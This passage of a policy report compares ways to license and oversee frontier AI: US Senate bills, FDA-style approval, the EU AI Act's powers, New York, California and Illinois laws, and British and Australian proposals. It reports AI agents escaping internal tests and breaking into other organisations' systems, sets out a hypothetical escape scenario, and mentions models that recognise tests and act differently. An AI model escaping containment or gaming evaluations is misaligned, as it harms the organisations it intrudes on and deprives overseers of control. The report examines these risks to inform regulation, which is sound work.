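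The computing limits are easier to apply in advance, though they depend on what officials count. Aguirre would include every computation that contributed to a model, even those that produced its training data. If a developer used 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train one model and then 2 × 10^26 to distill it into another, the second model would count as 1.1 × 10^27 and exceed the limit. This would stop developers from splitting one large project into several smaller ones. It would also make the total hard to calculate, because text from earlier models is now all over the internet, and part of the computation used to train them might count towards almost any new model.

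For a model running steadily, Aguirre roughly equates the figure used for the inference limit with the speed of the whole cluster. On that reading, a data centre with 200,000 H100s could break the limit just by answering many unrelated customer questions. Officials would also need a rule for distinguishing one very fast system from many ordinary ones.

### The AI Safety Board bill

In September 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a much milder bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would set up an AI Safety Board and require 45 days' access to a frontier model before its release.

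An access period gives officials time to examine a model but does not by itself let them block its release. The bill would create a release licence only if it required the developer to keep the model off the market until the Board approved it. Even then, the developer could train the model and use it internally without permission.

Warner's earlier bill, introduced in July, would impose a compulsory check without requiring a licence. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) explains that developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model weights at least 21 days before release. The NSA's director would then share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions", according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The law firm calls this a mandatory checkpoint "without a formal licensing regime".

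The July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its abilities. It covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health and safety, or that someone "could" modify to do so. That wording is broad, since people can modify almost any open-weight model. The minimum fine for ignoring the rules is $100,000 for each day the model stays available, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's daily revenue in August.

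A longer wait also has a drawback if foreign developers don't have to wait too. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If American companies had to hold back finished models for 45 days, the lead of the closed models available to customers would fall to about two and a half months.

Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the new bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner plans to try again.

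### How drug approval works

Supporters of licensing often point to medicine, where American law requires permission at two stages. Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trials. The trials can start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold".

Trials usually run in three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to several thousand patients. To sell the drug, the company must then show that it is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists check the data, and inspectors may visit the factory. The agency can also consult an outside committee but does not have to follow its advice. A standard review takes roughly a year. If the FDA refuses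 approval, the company can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court.

The FDA can withdraw its approval if new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe or does not work, but it must first offer the company a hearing, and the process can take years. In October 2020 the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit. The manufacturer fought the proposal, and the approval lasted until April 2023. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the Health Secretary can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

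An AI law could copy the FDA's two stages, with one permission to train and another to release, and its power of emergency suspension. The tests would be harder to copy. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular severe reaction. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the FDA can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This works because later patients broadly resemble those in the trial. With an AI model, 3,000 harmless conversations provide little evidence of how it will behave when attackers deliberately search for one that defeats its safeguards.

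A pill also stays the same after approval, whereas developers update their models and connect them to new tools. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. There is also no agreed result that a model must achieve, which is partly why the government could reportedly approve Fable 5 and demand its withdrawal days later. Without such a standard, it would be hard for an authority to justify a refusal or for a court to review one.

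The history of drug regulation suggests that licensing can begin before tests are perfect. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed about 100 people. The first modern randomised drug trials came only in the 1940s. But the 1938 law was weaker than today's, and let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, usually 60 days. Congress did not require explicit approval, or evidence that drugs worked, until 1962. AI legislation could likewise begin with a fixed waiting period and a power to refuse, then move to full licensing once the tests were good enough.

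### Who would gain from licensing

A common objection is that licences protect large companies. For example, a hypothetical application cost of $20 million would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Established developers could also keep selling their approved models while newcomers waited for approval.

A high threshold solves much of this problem, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to apply for a license. But if the authority lowered the threshold as algorithms improved, smaller developers would gradually need licenses too. Lower fees would help them, though the delay might hurt them more than the cost.

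Jeremy Howard warned in a 2023 essay, written partly in reply to the plan by Anderljung and colleagues, that safety rules would concentrate power. Warner's July bill gives Howard's argument some support, because it would deliver the weights of every new frontier model to the NSA, an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign computer systems.

Defenders of licensing can reply that power over frontier AI is already concentrated, since few organisations have 100,000 chips. A licence could spread some of that power by requiring developers to give outside researchers access. Inspectors could also test a model on the developer's own machines, so the licensing authority wouldn't need to keep the weights and thieves would have fewer copies to steal.

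Regulatory capture is a related danger, because the companies know the technology best and have the most to gain from shaping the rules. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley rejects letting them write the regulations and wants to hold them liable for harm caused by recklessly designed agents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Brad Carson's advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in asking for binding standards set by the government, with compulsory independent audits.

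Liability would not require officials to judge a model in advance, and it would give developers a reason to be careful in areas no regulator had thought of. But developers would pay only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Aguirre would combine liability with advance approval. Under his plan, developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable even if they had not been careless, but could avoid this stricter rule by getting an official body or accredited auditor to approve a safety case.

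A bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in late 2026 shows why critics worry about regulatory capture. It would let the government stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted. The high threshold and the required judge's order would make another sudden recall like the one in June much harder. These are reasonable protections against abuse of power, but they also benefit Anthropic.

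### Whether regulators know enough

An authority that lacks expertise may approve dangerous models or refuse harmless ones, and it will struggle to match AI companies' salaries. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, which shows that the government can test frontier models. Deciding which ones the public may have is harder, especially when the developer understands the evidence better than the official.

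The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce license independent organisations to assess AI developers, but it would not license the developers themselves, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for these assessors, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Licensing assessors would let the government draw on more experts than it could hire itself.

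Outside assessors can still be too close to the companies they examine. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. An AI authority could reduce this risk by choosing the assessors itself, paying them from a common fund, and keeping enough staff to repeat the most important tests.

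### Restricting development or building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even a skilled regulator should aim to restrict development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they group licensing with other policies that try to limit who has powerful AI. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce because the knowledge of how to build powerful AI is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that these policies make society more fragile, since everyone comes to depend on a few models with similar weaknesses, and few people outside the companies that build them learn how to defend against misuse.

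They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Many defences work better close to the target. A model asked to write a polite email often can't tell that it will be used for fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and any links.

The July intrusion partly supports their case, because Hugging Face stopped the attack before anyone knew who was responsible. Better defences would also work against GLM-5.2 and other models that American licences cannot cover. But resilience takes time to build, and attackers can act before updates reach users, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Defenders would benefit if licensing delayed the most dangerous new abilities, even by a few months.

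The disagreement is partly about how bad the worst outcome could be. If AI causes harm in many small incidents, society can learn from each and improve its defences. Requiring a licence before development makes more sense if a single failure could be irreversible, as Aguirre fears. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such scenarios are speculative and that licensing would sacrifice real defences to guard against them.

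### A single refusal based on several bodies' evidence

A single licensing authority can base its decision on evidence from several sources. The developer would submit a safety case, independent assessors would test the model, and government scientists would examine classified risks. A court could review a refusal to grant the licence. Anthropic's draft bill divides the work similarly, but it doesn't create a licence because the model stays legal until a judge acts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge.

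If one body weighs the evidence, it also doesn't have to give every reviewer a veto. Suppose each of three independent reviewers catches 60% of faults and wrongly objects to 10% of sound models. Giving each reviewer a veto stops 94% of faults but also blocks 27% of sound models. If the authority refuses a model only when at least two reviewers object, it blocks just 2.8% of sound models but catches only 65% of faults. An authority could refuse a model on one objection when the alleged fault might kill thousands of people, and require two objections for less serious faults. It could also ask for another test when the reviewers disagree.

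The right of appeal usually favours developers. A developer that is refused a licence has the money and the motive to go to court, whereas the people a dangerous model might harm may not know that the authority has approved it. Over time, this could push officials towards approving models. Drug law offers a partial remedy, since anyone can petition the FDA to reconsider an approval. An AI authority could allow similar petitions if it published its reasons for granting each licence, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

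## Laws that divide oversight among several bodies

No one needs a licence to develop frontier AI in the European Union, the United States, Britain or Australia. The EU and several American states have instead passed laws that divide oversight. Developers test their own models and report serious incidents, outside experts check some of their claims, and officials can demand information or impose fines. Only the EU's law also lets officials take a model off the market. The Australian government and a committee of British MPs want their countries to pass laws too.

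### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer AI in Europe, wherever they are based. Some of its rules apply to "general-purpose AI models", the kind behind chatbots and agents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

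The Act gives developers of the most advanced models extra duties. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, such as a biological attack, a major cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, says that developers must also have outside experts test very capable models and must monitor them once they are on the market, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

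National authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on these models. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that runs on a frontier model, the AI Office oversees the model and a national authority usually oversees the tool. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports both, and that the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

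### How the Commission can restrict a model

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It would normally use its main powers in this order:

1. **Request information.** *Article 91* (European Commission) allows the Commission to demand a developer's documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.
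2. **Evaluate the model.** The AI Office can do this if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code.
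3. **Request measures.** Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission can ask the developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before asking for information or measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case.

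The Commission may not have to take every step. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would let the Commission ask for a recall without evaluating the model. A court might reject that reading, since it would be odd for the harshest measure to need the least evidence. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes restriction as a step for serious cases, after an evaluation and corrective measures.

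A developer that ignores any of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. If Anthropic's turnover for a financial year were $65 billion, the annual rate it had reached by August, the maximum fine would be about $1.95 billion.

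The developer can challenge any of the Commission's decisions at the Court of Justice of the EU, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* explains. This is a clearer route of appeal than Anthropic had in June.

A recall would apply only to the European market. The developer could keep training the model, use it internally outside Europe and sell it to customers elsewhere. Unlike the June order, a recall would depend on where customers are rather than on their nationality. Companies can usually tell which country a customer is in, so a recall probably wouldn't force them to withdraw the model outside Europe.

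### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's known actions against developers have all been requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first request to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

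OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies a second set of questions on 6 November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices. It is also asking about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

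Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture. She said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. In the summer, however, both companies had told officials about the best-known break-ins before the public found out, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

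The Act may not cover these break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers say this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and that the agents were in the real world once they reached other companies' systems. However, that phrase seems to describe planned trials rather than accidents. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing creates a similar problem.

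### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI safety. The table compares the three laws and is based mostly on an overview by The Paypers. The date of the first Illinois audits comes from Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
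| What developers publish | Safety frameworks | Safety frameworks and reports on their models | Similar to California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Similar duty to report |
| Outside checks | State bodies can check companies' claims | A state office and a new university centre review the frameworks | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| Can officials order a developer to stop? | No | No | No |

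New York's law also requires large frontier developers to register with the state, but not to obtain a licence. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model with investors' money and avoid these duties.

New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its August revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes. The laws probably influence large developers less through fines than through publicity and what a published promise or an incident report might reveal in a later lawsuit. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A court in such a case might order a company to change its practices, but that would take much longer than an order from an official.

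*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's decision to start by gathering information. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

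How well this works depends on details that California is still settling. The Carnegie report mentions which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 as enacted counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might go unreported unless it met another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers.

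Governor Newsom has already proposed stronger rules. On 18 November he published the recommendations of an expert panel he had set up in September. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would shorten the reporting deadline to 48 hours and let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to show that they could shut their models down. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies instead of letting developers choose their own.

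The panel also wants California to be able to limit the use of AI to design more capable AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a limit would restrict development itself, which none of the three state laws does. The recommendations need legislation, which lawmakers can introduce when they return on 7 December.

### The ten gaps in Britain

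AISI, the British testing institute, has more experience of testing frontier models than most regulators, but it is not a regulator, and developers work with it by choice. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British oversight in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Six of them concern information and accountability: Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable, and it lacks a right of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, compulsory incident reports, adequate liability rules and enough protection for whistleblowers.

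The other four directly affect whether anyone could stop a dangerous model. The first is a lack of control over training, testing and internal deployment. The committee wants safeguards to apply during development. It also wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and tests. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes these powers, which would cover incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion much more clearly than the EU's Act does.

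The committee is concerned that developers judge the safety evidence for their own models before release. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but MPs also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them. Under the committee's plan, developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators proper access. They would also need a new assessment whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or use changed substantially, because a one-time, drug-style approval could miss such changes.

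Britain also lacks a power to stop a model. In October, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would act on convincing evidence of danger from British intelligence agencies or AISI. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw the model, and OpenAI's said it could halt training or deployment. But OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company does not always control models that others host, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. The committee's regulator could delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services, whether or not the developer agreed. To do this reliably, it would need authority over cloud companies as well as developers.

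The last of the four is irreversible release. The committee wants stronger safeguards for models that no one can recall. A British law could require these safeguards of anyone who publishes weights from Britain, but not of Z.ai in China.

The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A power to pause training would therefore mainly affect work done in Britain, such as at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. The regulator could keep other developers' models off the British market, but those developers could continue training them.

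The committee would also have ministers decide what risks society should accept, AISI supply technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the limits. This separation keeps scientists from having to make political choices and makes it hard for ministers to invent evidence to punish a company. But it could slow a decision in an emergency unless the law let the regulator act first and explain later.

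The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers rejected a national kill switch in September and have so far preferred cooperation. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching a "tipping point" and set up a cabinet committee on it. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Developers can still decline that help.

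### Australia's planned regulator

The Australian government went further towards compulsory rules on 10 November, when it announced a new regulator for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. The announcement came after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The government called both the incident and the company's disclosure of it inadequate or unacceptable. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties for companies: securing their models throughout development, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation, reporting incidents rapidly, publishing safety frameworks and adapting to updated standards.

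The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide technical advice. The announcement did not include a start date, a definition of a frontier company or an explicit power to shut down a model.

Australia also has to decide whether the government may use a company's incident report against it. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on this, to encourage companies to report early and openly. A review of the health website incident suggested something similar, and the government accepted. Without such limits, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible, but limits that are too broad could let a careless developer escape punishment by reporting the incident. One compromise would be to bar officials from using the report itself but let them act on evidence they find independently.

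### One incident under all these laws

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, agents escape from an internal test at a large developer in San Francisco. They run on an unreleased model, but the company already sells an earlier version in Europe. The agents break into a hospital supplier in Germany, a government website in Australia and a university in Britain, but nobody is hurt.

- **The first hour.** If the company's monitoring works, staff receive an alert and stop the agents. No official knows about the escape yet. If the monitoring fails, the agents continue, and only their victims are in a position to respond.
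- **The first day.** The German supplier notices an intruder and disconnects some of its machines. Separate EU cybersecurity rules may require it to warn a national authority within 24 hours. That authority would then know about an attack, but probably not that AI agents were responsible. The developer might know that its agents had escaped, but not whom they had reached.
- **Thursday 4 March.** If the developer recognised a critical safety incident on Monday morning, its 72 hours to report to New York run out. New York's regulator can ask questions and penalise a late report, but it cannot order the company to stop testing.
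- **Saturday 6 March.** The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers that signed it five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. If the AI Office accepts that the Act applies, it can begin asking for information.
- **Tuesday 16 March.** California's 15 days run out. Because nobody was hurt, the company may argue that it has nothing to report.
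- **The following months.** The AI Office can consult the AI Board, evaluate the version on sale and ask the company to withdraw it from Europe. The first Illinois audit comes in 2028.

Britain would have no AI law requiring the developer to report the incident, and neither would Australia unless it had passed its planned law by then. AISI would hear about the incident if the company volunteered the information or another agency passed it on.

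The laws also do not clearly assign several decisions to any authority. The earlier version may have the same fault as the unreleased model, but no regulator would have checked either one for it by the time the agents escaped. It is unclear which authority should warn the other countries. The developer alone would decide when to restart the tests, as OpenAI did in October.

Each reporting deadline also depends on when the developer realises what has happened. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Counted from that discovery, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, 12 days after the attack began, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, 24 days after it began. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before either date. Legal deadlines matter more for incidents that a company could keep quiet.

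### Errors that a second overseer can catch

The best argument for several overseers is that one can reject an account that another would have accepted. For example, the AI Office found the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, and Australia criticised OpenAI's disclosure. Neither action prevented an incident, but both put pressure on a developer to explain itself further. Separate reporting channels also help, since a whistleblower or a business customer may report a fault that the developer has missed or hidden.

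Divided oversight is probably harder to capture too. A company that wanted to weaken every law would have to persuade lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Springfield. Tam notes that the Trump administration has favoured voluntary safeguards. Three states have still passed binding laws. If only the federal government could regulate AI, developers in those states would face much weaker requirements.

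But separate agencies may depend on the same small group of experts. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs would keep working with them. Two contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. This doesn't show that the report was biased, but a company that influences the people who advise five agencies may not need to capture the agencies themselves.

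### Duplication, blind spots and delay

The same incident could require separate reports to New York, California and the EU, each with its own definitions and deadlines. The paperwork would cost a large developer very little compared with its revenue. More seriously, it could take engineers away from containing the incident, since they may be the people best able to write the reports. A common form would reduce the work without requiring one regulator to replace the others.

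Repeated inspections also create a security risk. A draft of the EU's procedural rules would let the Commission inspect a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Each government that kept a copy of the weights would give thieves another target. Testing models on the developer's own machines would avoid this.

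Several overseers can also miss the same thing. Under all these laws, regulators get much of their information from developers, and Virkkunen says that developers don't always know what their agents are doing. If a company's own monitoring misses an escape, the company won't report it to New York, Sacramento or Brussels, and adding another regulator would not help.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, some European researchers and campaigners note that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They call for officials who can verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is already building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

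Independent testing needs money and skilled staff, and governments differ widely in how much of each they have. The US government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A small agency may have the legal right to inspect a model but lack staff who can find its faults.

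Delay is the best-documented weakness. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. When the Commission sent its second questions on 6 November, it had held its enforcement powers for 96 days and was still trying to establish how many incidents there had been. Careful fact-finding is reasonable before a fine or a permanent restriction, but when agents are already loose, only the developer, the victims and the companies hosting the agents can act quickly enough to contain them.

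Governments could at least share information sooner. If New York passed a 72-hour report straight to officials in Berlin, London and Canberra, they could warn the victims while the evidence was fresh. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree, as part of a "Manchester Compact" on AI, that developers should report incidents quickly. Their leaders are not due to sign it until November 2027.
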